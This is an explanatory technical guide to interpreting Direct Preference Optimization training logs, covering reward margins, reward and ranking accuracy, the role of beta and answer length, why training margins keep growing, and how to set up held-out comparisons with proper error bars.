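# Reading reward margins in preference tuning: how to tell improvement from overfitting

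## What a preference-tuning log shows

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training, usually a late one, that makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which a human labeller or an AI judge has marked as better. Practitioners call the better answer "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 403*, a lesson for users of its training service, Tinker, gives an example in which the prompt is a request to explain gravity in one sentence. The chosen answer describes a force that attracts objects with mass toward each other, and the rejected answer compares gravity to magnets, "but for everything".

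A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product is tiny for any answer of normal length, so programs use its natural logarithm, measured in nats. An answer at -250 nats has probability e^-250, and a rise of one nat makes it about 2.7 times as likely.

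Before preference tuning, a model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train it to reproduce good example answers. Preference tuning starts with two copies of the resulting model. Developers train one copy, called the policy, and keep the other, called the reference model, fixed so they can measure how much the policy has changed. They also keep some preference pairs out of training, and use these held-out pairs to check whether changes in the policy extend beyond the pairs it was trained on.

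The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a separate reward model, a network that scores answers, and then train the policy to earn high scores without drifting too far from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss on the pairs, now known as DPO, could replace both steps. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a textbook chapter that covers models as recent as Olmo 3 (2025), Lambert writes that DPO and its relatives give slightly worse results than reinforcement learning but are still used extensively for leading models because they are simple.

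### The loss and the reward inside it

DPO trains no reward model, but its logs include rewards because its derivation expresses reward in terms of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus β times the policy's divergence from the reference model, where beta (β) is a setting that controls how strongly divergence is penalized. The known solution is to multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solve this equation for the reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

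The prompt term is impractical to compute because it involves a sum over every possible answer. DPO avoids computing it by assuming the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The prompt term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the difference.

With π for the policy, π_ref for the reference model, x for the prompt and y for an answer, the part that survives is the implicit reward:

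implicit reward of y = β × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The reward margin of a pair is the difference between two such rewards:

reward margin = implicit reward of the chosen answer − implicit reward of the rejected answer

And the DPO loss on the pair is

loss = −log σ(reward margin) = log(1 + e^(−reward margin))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average of this loss over the training pairs.

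A positive implicit reward means that the policy now gives the answer more probability than the reference model does. It doesn't measure quality, so even a bad answer can have a positive reward. The margin has a more definite meaning because, under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(margin) is the policy's implied probability that a labeller would prefer the chosen answer. That probability is 50% at a margin of 0 and 88% at a margin of 2.0.

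Take one pair, with β = 0.1:

| Answer | Reference model (nats) | Policy (nats) | Change (nats) | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | -250 | -245 | +5 | +0.5 |
| Rejected | -260 | -275 | -15 | -1.5 |

The margin is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2.0, and the loss is log(1 + e^-2) = 0.127. The margin would also be 2.0 if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 20 nats and the rejected answer's had not changed, or if both had fallen and the rejected answer's had fallen by 20 nats more.

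### What the libraries log, and where the numbers start

Many people run DPO through TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face. The library's documentation page *DPO Trainer* defines each logged metric. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Thinking Machines' guide for Tinker users, shows a sample log with most of the same quantities under other names.

| Quantity (averages over pairs) | Name in TRL | Name in Tinker | Value before any update |
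|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | `loss` | `dpo_loss` | 0.693 |
| Implicit reward, chosen answers | `rewards/chosen` | `chosen_reward` | 0 |
| Implicit reward, rejected answers | `rewards/rejected` | `rejected_reward` | 0 |
| Reward margin | `rewards/margins` | `margin` | 0 |
| Reward accuracy | `rewards/accuracies` | `accuracy` | 0 if all pairs tie exactly |
| Log-probability of the answers | `logps/chosen`, `logps/rejected` | absent from the sample | the reference model's values |

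TRL also logs the model's raw output scores (`logits/chosen` and `logits/rejected`), the entropy of its predictions, its token-level accuracy on the chosen answers, the gradient size, the learning rate and some counters. It computes the same metrics on held-out pairs if the user supplies them. The Tinker sample adds the number of pairs and tokens, the time per batch and a negative log-likelihood on test data, but it doesn't log a margin on held-out pairs. Open Instruct, the training code of the research institute Ai2, uses nearly the same metric names as TRL.

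Unless the user supplies another reference model, TRL uses the policy as it stood before training. The two models are then identical at the first step, so every log-probability difference and every margin is zero, and the loss is log(1 + e^0) = ln 2, or about 0.693. If the first logged loss is clearly different, either it is an average over several updates or the reference model is not the model the policy started from.

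Reward accuracy is the share of pairs whose margin is above zero, meaning that the chosen reward is higher than the rejected one. TRL does not count a tie as a win, so a run that begins with only ties begins at an accuracy of 0. Rounding errors can break some of the ties in either direction, so the first printed value may be 0.02 or 0.3 without meaning anything. A tutorial by WalkingLabs gives about 0.5 as the level from which accuracy rises. That is a fair guide once small updates have separated the rewards, but a value near 0 at the first step is not evidence that the labels are swapped.

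A logged number may not match its definition. In the Tinker sample, from step 50 of a run, the chosen reward is 0.0536 and the rejected reward is 0.0322, a difference of 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021, a tenth of that. The guide's example command sets β to 0.1, so the code seems to have multiplied by β twice, although the guide does not mention this. The smaller margin is inconsistent with the logged loss of 0.684. Because the DPO loss is a convex function of the margin, its average over pairs cannot be lower than the loss at the average margin. That minimum is 0.692 for a margin of 0.0021 and 0.682 for a margin of 0.0215, so only the larger margin is consistent with the log. The printouts in the Thinking Machines tutorial include β only once, so the error may be limited to one version of the code. Subtracting the logged rejected reward from the logged chosen reward avoids the problem.

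### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Reward accuracy compares the policy with a reference model, so a value of 75% does not mean that the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability in three out of four pairs. The share of pairs in which it does is called ranking accuracy, which does not use a reference model. The two measures can disagree on the same pair.

A pair can count as a success for reward accuracy and a failure for ranking accuracy. Suppose the chosen answer is the one from the worked example, at -250 nats under the reference model and -245 under the policy, but the rejected answer is a short one that was likely from the outset, at -220 under the reference model and -235 under the policy. The rewards are still +0.5 and -1.5, so the margin is 2.0, the loss is 0.127, and the pair counts as a success for reward accuracy. But the rejected answer is still 10 nats above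 the chosen one under the policy, which makes it about 22,000 times as likely, so the pair fails on ranking accuracy. The opposite can also happen. If the chosen answer falls from -250 to -252 while the rejected answer rises from -300 to -290, the margin is -1.2, even though the policy ranks the two correctly throughout.

A rearrangement of the margin shows what is going on:

policy's log-probability gap = reward margin / β + reference model's log-probability gap

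where each gap is the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's. In the disputed pair the reference model starts 30 nats on the wrong side, training moves the gap by 20, and 10 remain. The loss depends only on the movement. It does not register how far there was to go.

This is common in real models. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found a ranking accuracy of 42% for each of two openly available DPO-tuned models, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, on the validation pairs of the public AlpacaFarm dataset. They also found that DPO rarely corrects the order of a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested Tulu 2 models on human-labelled pairs and reports an accuracy of 76.3% for the implicit reward and 46.2% for the policy's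 own probabilities.

A ranking accuracy below one half is partly an effect of answer length. Every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability, and chosen answers tend to be longer, so the measure is biased against them. When Chen and colleagues divided by length, the two models rose to 54% and 53%, which is still poor, and nobody knows how to sample text from length-corrected probabilities. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more practical than reward accuracy, because users receive text sampled from the policy and not from its ratio to a reference model, but they don't recommend it as a measure of quality. Reward accuracy shows how often training has moved the policy toward the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The logs above don't show how often the policy now gives the chosen answer the higher probability, and this can't be worked out from the average log-probabilities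 of chosen and rejected answers, because it requires a comparison within each pair.

### What the size of a margin depends on

β is part of the unit. A margin of 2.0 stands for a shift of 20 nats at β = 0.1 and only 4 nats at β = 0.5. The tutorial by Thinking Machines runs the same log-probabilities through the loss at three settings: with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 the margin prints as 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.625, and the loss as 0.662, 0.633 and 0.431. Nothing about the model differs between those lines. Reward accuracy is 1.00 in all of them, since a positive factor cannot change a sign. The example also shows why a high β keeps the policy close to the reference model: fewer nats of movement are enough to bring the loss down.

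A beginner in the forum thread *DPO* reported chosen rewards of 15 and rejected rewards of -35 and asked what the numbers meant, since they were clearly not probabilities. The answer depends on β. The margin is 50, so training had widened the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses by an average of 500 nats if β was 0.1, or 5,000 if β was 0.01.

When a log omits β, two rows are enough to recover it. The model card for Hugging Face's 7-billion-parameter *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* includes held-out metrics from a DPO run. Between steps 100 and 900, the mean log-probability of the rejected answers falls by 153.9 nats and their mean reward by 1.539, so β, the ratio of the two changes, must be 0.01. (A configuration that a user posted in *Fine-tune a SFT model with direct preference optimization (DPO) Notebook*, for a model of that name, has the same value.) The run's final margin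 of 0.664 looks modest because β is small. It corresponds to 66 nats, and at β = 0.1 the same probabilities would have produced a margin of 6.6.

Answer length also affects the margin. As Lambert notes, the log-probability in the DPO formula is a sum over the answer's tokens, not an average per token. The values in the Zephyr log run from about -246 to -404, far too low for a typical single token, although TRL's documentation could suggest a per-token average by describing `logps/chosen` as an average log-probability assigned to the tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats, a 20-token answer gains 1 nat, or 0.1 of reward at β = 0.1, while a 400-token answer gains 20 nats, or 2.0. Long answers therefore dominate the average margin, and a difference in length can create a margin by itself. If the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, the same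 uniform rise produces a margin of 1.0, although the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better. TRL offers a variant of the loss, `sigmoid_norm`, that divides by the number of tokens to reduce this bias.

Finally, the logged margin is a mean, and very different sets of pairs can have the same mean. Two pairs with margins of 2.0 each have an average loss of 0.127. Two pairs with margins of 6 and -2 have the same mean margin but an average loss of 1.06, which is higher than the 0.693 at the start of training. The logged loss gives a rough check on how much the margins vary. If every held-out pair in the Zephyr run had the mean margin of 0.664, the loss would be 0.415. The loss on the card is 0.547, and the excess comes from the spread of margins around the mean. The reward accuracy is 74%, so about a quarter of the pairs have a margin of zero or below.

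Zephyr-7B-β, an earlier model, is a more extreme case. The model card *zephyr 7b beta 5.0bpw exl2* reproduces its evaluation figures, which include a loss of 0.750, higher than at the first step, despite a mean margin of 3.80 and a reward accuracy of 78%. If every pair had the mean margin, the loss would be 0.022. The loss can be this high because a correctly ordered pair can improve on its starting loss by at most 0.693, however large its margin grows, while a pair with a margin of -5 has a loss of 5.0.

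## Why the training margin keeps growing

The DPO loss on a pair falls whenever the reward margin rises, and it never quite reaches zero, so training tends to go on widening the margin. How fast depends on the margin the pair already has. With m for the margin, the slope of log(1 + e^(−m)) is −σ(−m). The margin is itself β times the number of nats by which training has widened the log-probability gap between the two answers, which brings in another factor of β. For a single pair, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive is

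gradient of loss = −β × σ(−m) × [gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)]

The term in brackets is the direction of parameter change that widens the gap fastest. The factor in front of it, β × σ(−m), is the pair's weight in the update.

| Margin m | σ(−m) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.881 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

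Every pair starts with a weight of β/2. The weight can at most double if the model badly misjudges the pair, and it falls to about 1/200 of its starting value at a margin of 6. Rafailov and colleagues consider the weighting important because training without it could make the model degenerate.

### A pair with one label has no best margin

Most preference datasets record a single verdict for each pair, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace this to the Bradley-Terry model in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one answer always wins, the model requires σ(m) = 1, and no finite margin m satisfies that. The best policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, the setting meant to keep the policy near the reference model.

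People rarely all prefer the same answer, but a small sample can make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and with only one rater the preference always looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF suffers less from this because its separate reward model usually underfits the labels, which keeps its rewards finite, while DPO lacks that protection. They mention early stopping as a partial remedy and propose a loss with a finite target margin.

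In mathematics, a preference label can be certain because one solution is correct and the other isn't, so more raters would not change it. But *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that correct and incorrect solutions share many tokens, so driving the incorrect one toward zero probability can damage the model's general performance.

The margin grows more slowly as it gets larger. Under plain gradient descent, the margin m of a single pair rises at a rate proportional to σ(−m), which is close to e^(−m) once m is large, so the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. If the bracket in the gradient keeps the same length throughout, a pair that takes 100 steps to go from 0 to 2 needs about 590 more to reach 4 and another 4,200 to reach 6.

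*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves the same behaviour for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has the same form as DPO's. The proof applies to linearly separable data, meaning that some setting of the classifier's weights gets every training example right. On such data, gradient descent with a small fixed step takes the loss to zero roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The weights grow without limit, in proportion to log t, and so do the margins of all the training examples. A language model is not a linear classifier, and extending the result to deep networks requires strong assumptions, such as training only one layer. But a model with billions of parameters can usually fit each of a few thousand pairs individually, so we should expect the training margins to keep growing slowly for a long time.

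### The best margin when raters disagree

Suppose instead that the data includes every vote and that a share p of the raters prefers the chosen answer. The average loss on the pair is

p × log(1 + e^(−m)) + (1 − p) × log(1 + e^m)

and its slope is σ(m) − p. The loss is lowest where σ(m) = p, at

m = log(p / (1 − p))

That gives a margin of 1.39 when 80% of raters agree, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. Once the margin exceeds the value for a given level of agreement, the minority votes lower it more than the majority votes raise it.

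Chen and colleagues prove an equivalent result for the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. In their version, how far the policy must move from the reference model depends on β. At 80% agreement, the distance is 13.9 nats with β = 0.1 and 139 nats with β = 0.01, but the best margin is 1.39 in both cases.

Individual votes are seldom available because, as Chen and colleagues note, the vast majority of datasets use one rater per pair or release only the aggregate label. Disagreement can still limit the margin because a model doesn't learn each pair in isolation. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a thorough answer and a brief one, and raters choose the thorough answer in 800 of them. A policy that has only learned to respond to thoroughness must favour the thorough answer equally in all 1,000 pairs, and its training loss is lowest when that margin is 1.39. A policy that has also learned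 the peculiarities of each pair can match all 1,000 labels, including the 200 that favour the brief answer, and every margin can then grow indefinitely.

Memorization removes the limit in this example. A margin above 1.39 would not prove that the policy had memorized pairs, because it might instead have found a real feature that distinguishes the 200 exceptions, and the training margin would look the same in both cases.

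### Rising loss at constant accuracy

If raters split the same way on new pairs, the policy that responds only to thoroughness has a margin of +m on 80% of them and −m on the other 20%. Its average loss on these pairs is then log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.2m.

| m | Mean margin | Loss | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 80% |
| 1.39 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.53 | 80% |
| 4 | 2.40 | 0.82 | 80% |
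| 6 | 3.60 | 1.20 | 80% |

As m grows, the mean margin keeps rising and the accuracy stays the same, while the loss falls to a minimum of 0.50 and then climbs. At about m = 3.3, the loss passes 0.693, its value before training. The policy gets the same pairs right and wrong in every row of the table, and only its confidence increases. Past the minimum, greater confidence adds more loss on the 20% of pairs the policy gets wrong than it removes on the rest.

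Real margins vary more in size than this. Zephyr-7B-β's evaluation loss was above its starting value, but it would have been about twice as high (1.49) if all the margins had been the same size and differed only in sign. The wrong margins must therefore have been smaller on the whole than the right ones.

Soudry and colleagues prove a version of this for their classifier. If the weights are heading in a direction that misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises at least as fast as log t. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the share of validation images the network misclassified fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The network was still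 getting better at classification, which is what mattered, and Soudry and colleagues recommend using the error rate rather than the validation loss to decide when to stop.

That advice applies only partly to DPO. A classifier's prediction depends on which class has the highest score, so doubling all its weights doesn't change its answers. A language model generates text by sampling from its probabilities, and a larger margin means those probabilities have moved further from the reference model's. Margin growth can therefore change what the model writes, for better or worse, even when reward accuracy stays the same. Chen and colleagues found that win rate can start to fall while the loss is still improving.

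### Which pairs the growth comes from

The loss depends only on how the trained model's probabilities have changed relative to the reference model, so when the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, the loss on that pair starts to fall long before the trained model ranks it correctly.

Chen and colleagues based their finding that the order rarely changes on an experiment with three models (GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B). They trained each model with DPO, using three random seeds, on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two replies in a conversation. They then sorted 1,000 of the training pairs by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked the two replies correctly.

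In the Pythia run that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs had been corrected at the step with the lowest validation loss. Training had mostly enlarged the margins of pairs that were already in the right order. The margins of misranked pairs also rose, but usually not enough to correct the ranking. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that step, when the validation loss was already rising. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first of five epochs. Chen and colleagues report the main results across all three models, but on only one dataset.

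Their Theorem 4.1 gives the loss that a pair must reach before its order changes. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by c nats, training has to move the gap by c nats, which takes a margin of βc and therefore a loss of −log σ(βc) or less. With β = 0.1:

| Reference model's error (nats) | Margin needed | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.0067 |
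| 100 | 10.0 | 0.000045 |

To correct a 20-nat error, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.127, by which point the pair has lost about three quarters of its initial weight. For a 100-nat error, the weight is almost zero before the order changes. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem as a region in which a policy can become trapped. In that region, the policy has improved on the reference model but still prefers the rejected answer, and the gradient weakens as the policy approaches the point where the order would change.

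Even perfect training would leave some of these pairs in the wrong order. At 80% agreement and β = 0.1, the best policy moves the gap by 13.9 nats, so a 20-nat error shrinks only to 6.1 nats. At 90% agreement, the best policy moves it by 22.0 nats, just enough to correct the error. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the poor ranking accuracy such cases could explain, using AlpacaFarm pairs that four raters had each voted on. Perfect training would have given Zephyr-7B-DPO a ranking accuracy of 99% at the median of the β values they tried, compared with the 42% they observed. By that estimate, nearly all of the shortfall comes from training that ends far from the optimum. The 99% figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as 99.9% agreement. When only 80% of people prefer an answer, four raters will still all choose it about 41% of the time.

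The hardest pairs in HH-RLHF also give reason to doubt how much ranking matters. In one, a user says they will check a VPN service on a review site. The chosen reply is a long paragraph about comparing VPNs, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The reference model favoured the short reply by 457.6 nats. At β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10^-20 to reverse that. The reversal isn't a sensible goal, because any particular long paragraph is far less likely than a two-word stock phrase, even from a model that nearly always writes long, helpful replies. It is more worrying that the pair's loss at the best checkpoint averaged 3.05 over three seeds, well above 0.693, so on the whole training had pushed this pair in the wrong direction.

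Cho, who worked on the study with Chen, offers a further explanation in *Continued musing on DPO*. He replaces the DPO loss with a simpler hinge loss, which is exactly zero once the policy's gap is at least as favourable as the reference model's. A misranked pair can meet that condition without changing order. Cho also argues that learning comes mostly from pairs the reference model already ranks correctly, but this depends on the reference model counting for more in the loss than the policy does. In standard DPO they count equally, and every pair has the same weight of β/2 at the first step. Chen and colleagues' results fit the simpler account well enough, in which training moves many gaps by a modest amount and misranked pairs need a larger change to be ranked correctly.

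### β and the speed of growth

The gradient implies that a larger β makes the margin grow faster, at least early in training and with the learning rate held fixed. This contradicts the common advice that a large β makes the margin grow slowly. For example, WalkingLabs' *Training Metrics* says that at β = 1.0 the policy is heavily constrained and margins "may grow slowly or barely grow".

Take one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, and let G be the squared length of the bracket in the gradient formula. The parameters move by η × β × σ(−m) times the bracket, which has this effect:

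change in log-probability gap = η × β × σ(−m) × G

change in margin = η × β² × σ(−m) × G

The second line has an extra β because the margin is β times the movement of the gap. Raising β from 0.1 to 1.0 makes the first step move the gap 10 times as far and the margin 100 times as far. *SP^2DPO* (2026) also describes β as controlling how strongly DPO pushes the policy away from the reference model.

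Later in the run, the effect of β is more complicated because a large β also brings the loss close to zero sooner. The middle columns below show a single pair trained with plain gradient descent until η × G × (number of steps) reaches 1,000, with G constant. The last column shows the margin if the gap has moved by 20 nats in every case, which is closer to what Adam does early on.

| β | Margin, gradient descent | Gap movement, gradient descent (nats) | Margin after 20 nats |
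|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 21.8 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Adam, the optimizer used in most language model training, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. A constant factor in the gradients, such as β, scales both the update and the estimate it is divided by, so it nearly cancels. The policy then moves by about the same number of nats per step at any β, and the margin grows in proportion to β instead of β². RMSProp, which Chen and colleagues used for their DPO runs, divides updates in a similar way.

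The same division weakens the logarithmic slowdown. When σ(−m) shrinks on all pairs together, Adam partly compensates by taking larger steps relative to the gradient, so a training margin can climb faster than the gradient descent calculation suggests. The closest theoretical result is in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018), which shows that for linear models with an exponential loss, gradient descent with steps that compensate for vanishing gradients converges to the widest-margin solution at a rate of log t/√t instead of 1/log t. Adam is a different algorithm, and when Soudry and colleagues tried it on a toy dataset, it fitted all the training examples but settled on a different solution from gradient descent. Neither result gives a formula for the margin curve of a DPO run, which also depends on the learning-rate schedule and the mix of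 easy and hard pairs in each batch.

The common advice is right about distance from the reference model, since with a larger β the model's log-probabilities need to move fewer nats from the reference model's to reach a given margin. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO disturbed the geometry of a model's weights more with a low β than with a high one. The outputs also changed more with a low β. The average length of a Mistral 7B model's answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 790 before DPO to 1,194 with β = 0.3 and 1,347 with β = 0.1.

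WalkingLabs suggests training the same model with β at 0.01 and at 0.5 and comparing the curves, which would test how β affects the speed of margin growth. With Adam and an unchanged learning rate, the early margins should be about 50 times larger at 0.5.

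## Setting up the held-out comparison

A comparison between training and held-out pairs only works if the policy was not trained on the held-out pairs and both sets are scored the same way.

### Splitting the data

It is better to split the data by prompt than by pair, so that all the pairs for one prompt end up on the same side. Many datasets have several pairs per prompt. If raters rank four answers to a prompt, that makes six pairs, and each answer appears in three of them. If a random 10% of these pairs were held out, about 98% of the held-out pairs would have both answers in the training set.

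The leak can even be exact. A reward margin is the difference between two rewards, so the margins for one prompt add up:

margin of A over C = margin of A over B + margin of B over C

If A-B and B-C are training pairs and A-C is held out, the held-out margin is the sum of the two training margins, so it will grow even if the policy has only memorized the training pairs. Conversations need the same care, because two examples may be different turns of the same one.

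The next step is to remove near-duplicates. A simple method is to convert prompts to lower case, strip the punctuation and look for prompts that share most of their five-word sequences. Paraphrases are harder to catch and require comparing embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent text. Public datasets also share prompts. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports that UltraFeedback and Nectar, two large datasets labelled by GPT-4, both include prompts from ShareGPT, FLAN and Evol-Instruct, and that Nectar also includes some from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Someone who trains on UltraFeedback and tests on Nectar may therefore be testing on training prompts with different answers.

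### Scoring both sets

The comparison uses a training probe, which is a random sample of training pairs about as large as the held-out set and fixed for the whole run. The probe and the held-out set are scored at the same checkpoints, starting before the first update. The ordinary training log can't replace the probe because each logged value comes from different pairs. TRL can evaluate both sets during a run as separate named datasets, but its evaluation is off by default.

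Dropout should be off for all scoring. It randomly disables parts of a network during training, which adds noise to the log-probabilities, so a margin measured with it isn't comparable to one measured without it. TRL disables it in both the policy and the reference model by default. Truncation settings also have to match across measurements. TRL cuts each sequence to 1,024 tokens by default and keeps the start, so a long prompt can leave little or nothing of either answer to score.

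The last step is to save the results for each pair. TRL logs only averages, so this usually takes a short script that runs over the saved checkpoints. For each pair, the script should record the prompt's identifier, the length of each answer, and the log-probability of each answer under both the policy and the reference model. These are enough to calculate the margin at any β, the reward accuracy and the ranking accuracy. The script needs to calculate the reference model's log-probabilities only once.

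### Training metrics in the first epoch

During the first epoch, the margins in the training log behave almost like held-out margins. At each step, the program calculates the loss and margins on a batch before updating the parameters. Each pair comes up once per epoch, so the policy has not yet trained on the pairs it is scoring. The logged margins can still differ from held-out margins because the batch may contain prompts that came up earlier in other pairs, and because a logged value can average over several updates.

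From the second epoch on, the policy has already trained on every pair, and the training loss often drops abruptly when that epoch begins. TRL trains for three epochs by default, so two thirds of a default run's log comes from repeated pairs.

In a one-epoch run, the training-batch margin and the held-out margin can rise together even if the policy is memorizing heavily. The probe can reveal this memorization because its margin is measured on pairs after the policy has trained on them. Halfway through the epoch, though, the policy has trained on only about half of the probe pairs, so the gap between the probe and held-out margins shows only about half of the effect. Recording when each probe pair is used in training lets you compare the pairs the policy has trained on with those it hasn't reached yet.

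### How many pairs

Accuracy on a sample of pairs is an estimate. If the accuracy is a and the n pairs are independent, its standard error is

standard error = sqrt(a(1 − a)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. At an accuracy of 80%:

| Held-out pairs | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
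|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.0 | 70.2% to 89.8% |
| 500 | 1.8 | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 78.2% to 81.8% |

The differences people look for are often smaller than these intervals. When Lin and colleagues tuned DPO for Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback, they tried 12 combinations of β, learning rate and number of epochs, and validation accuracy ranged only from 78.1% to 80.5%. If the best and worst settings were each evaluated on a separate sample of 500 pairs, the standard error of the difference between them would be 2.6 points, which is larger than the 2.4-point difference itself.

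Pairs for the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than independent pairs. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation. On three real evaluations, they were between 1.1 and 3.05 times as large as the simple ones. If 2,000 held-out pairs come from 500 prompts, the standard error at 80% accuracy is between 0.9 points, if pairs for the same prompt are unrelated, and 1.8 points, if they always agree. The easiest solution is to hold out one pair per prompt. Another is to estimate the error by repeatedly resampling whole groups of pairs that share a prompt, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for clustered and paired comparisons.

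### Comparing checkpoints and runs

Two checkpoints scored on the same pairs usually agree on most of them, and a paired test uses only the pairs on which they differ. Suppose accuracy on 2,000 held-out pairs rises from 79% to 81%, a net gain of 40 pairs. If the two figures came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points, and a gain of 2 points could easily be chance. But suppose both checkpoints were scored on the same pairs, and the later one corrected 70 of the earlier one's errors and made 30 new ones. If the checkpoints were equally good, the net change across those 100 pairs would have a standard deviation of sqrt(100), or 10, so a gain of 40 is four standard deviations from zero. With 220 corrections and 180 new errors, the same gain would be only two standard deviations from zero.

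Miller's general formula also works for the held-out loss. It takes the difference between the two scores on each pair, then computes the standard error of those differences. When the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the comparison. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half. Paired tests are less useful for the mean margin, because a highly significant increase may only mean that all the margins have grown in scale.

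A paired test can show that one checkpoint beats another on pairs of this kind, but not that one β or learning rate is better than another, because repeating the run with a different random seed would produce different checkpoints. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over three seeds for Gemma-7B trained with DPO on Chatbot Arena, a set of conversations in which users chose between two models' answers. Small batches add to the randomness. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) analyses DPO with some of the labels flipped and puts the random fluctuations around the predicted behaviour at the order of 1/√B for a batch of B pairs, so quadrupling the batch size would roughly halve them.

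You can compare two settings by running both with each seed on the same data split and taking the difference within each seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) does this over five seeds for models that describe another model's internal activations in words. The gain from adding DPO to supervised fine-tuning varied between seeds by much less than its average size, so even a noisy training process can give a stable improvement.

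With few seeds, the uncertainty remains large. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares its proposed method, GAPO, with SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model, and reports gains of 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points on three new seeds. The average gain is 3.1 points, but with only three seeds the 95% interval is 1.4 to 4.7. The paper lists the development seed separately, which is good practice because developers may have tuned the method to suit it.

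### The median, the negative margins and calibration

A few pairs with very large margins can dominate the mean. If 90 pairs have a margin of 0.2 and 10 have a margin of 10, the mean is 1.18 and the median is 0.2. Reporting both the mean and the median makes this skew visible. The share of pairs with a negative margin shows how often the policy has moved the wrong way. It should come with the number of exact ties, because some researchers count a tie as half a success.

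A policy is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, its predictions with a margin of 2 should be correct 88% of the time. We can check this by grouping held-out pairs by the size of the margin, ignoring its sign, and calculating the share of pairs in each group with a positive margin.

| Size of margin | Expected share correct |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
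| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 98% |

The groups should be based on the absolute value of the margin. A pair counts as correct when its margin is positive, so a group containing only margins near +2 would always be 100% correct. Including the pairs near −2 adds the cases where the policy was equally confident but wrong. Each group also needs enough pairs, because with 100 pairs the standard error at 88% accuracy is still 3.2 points.

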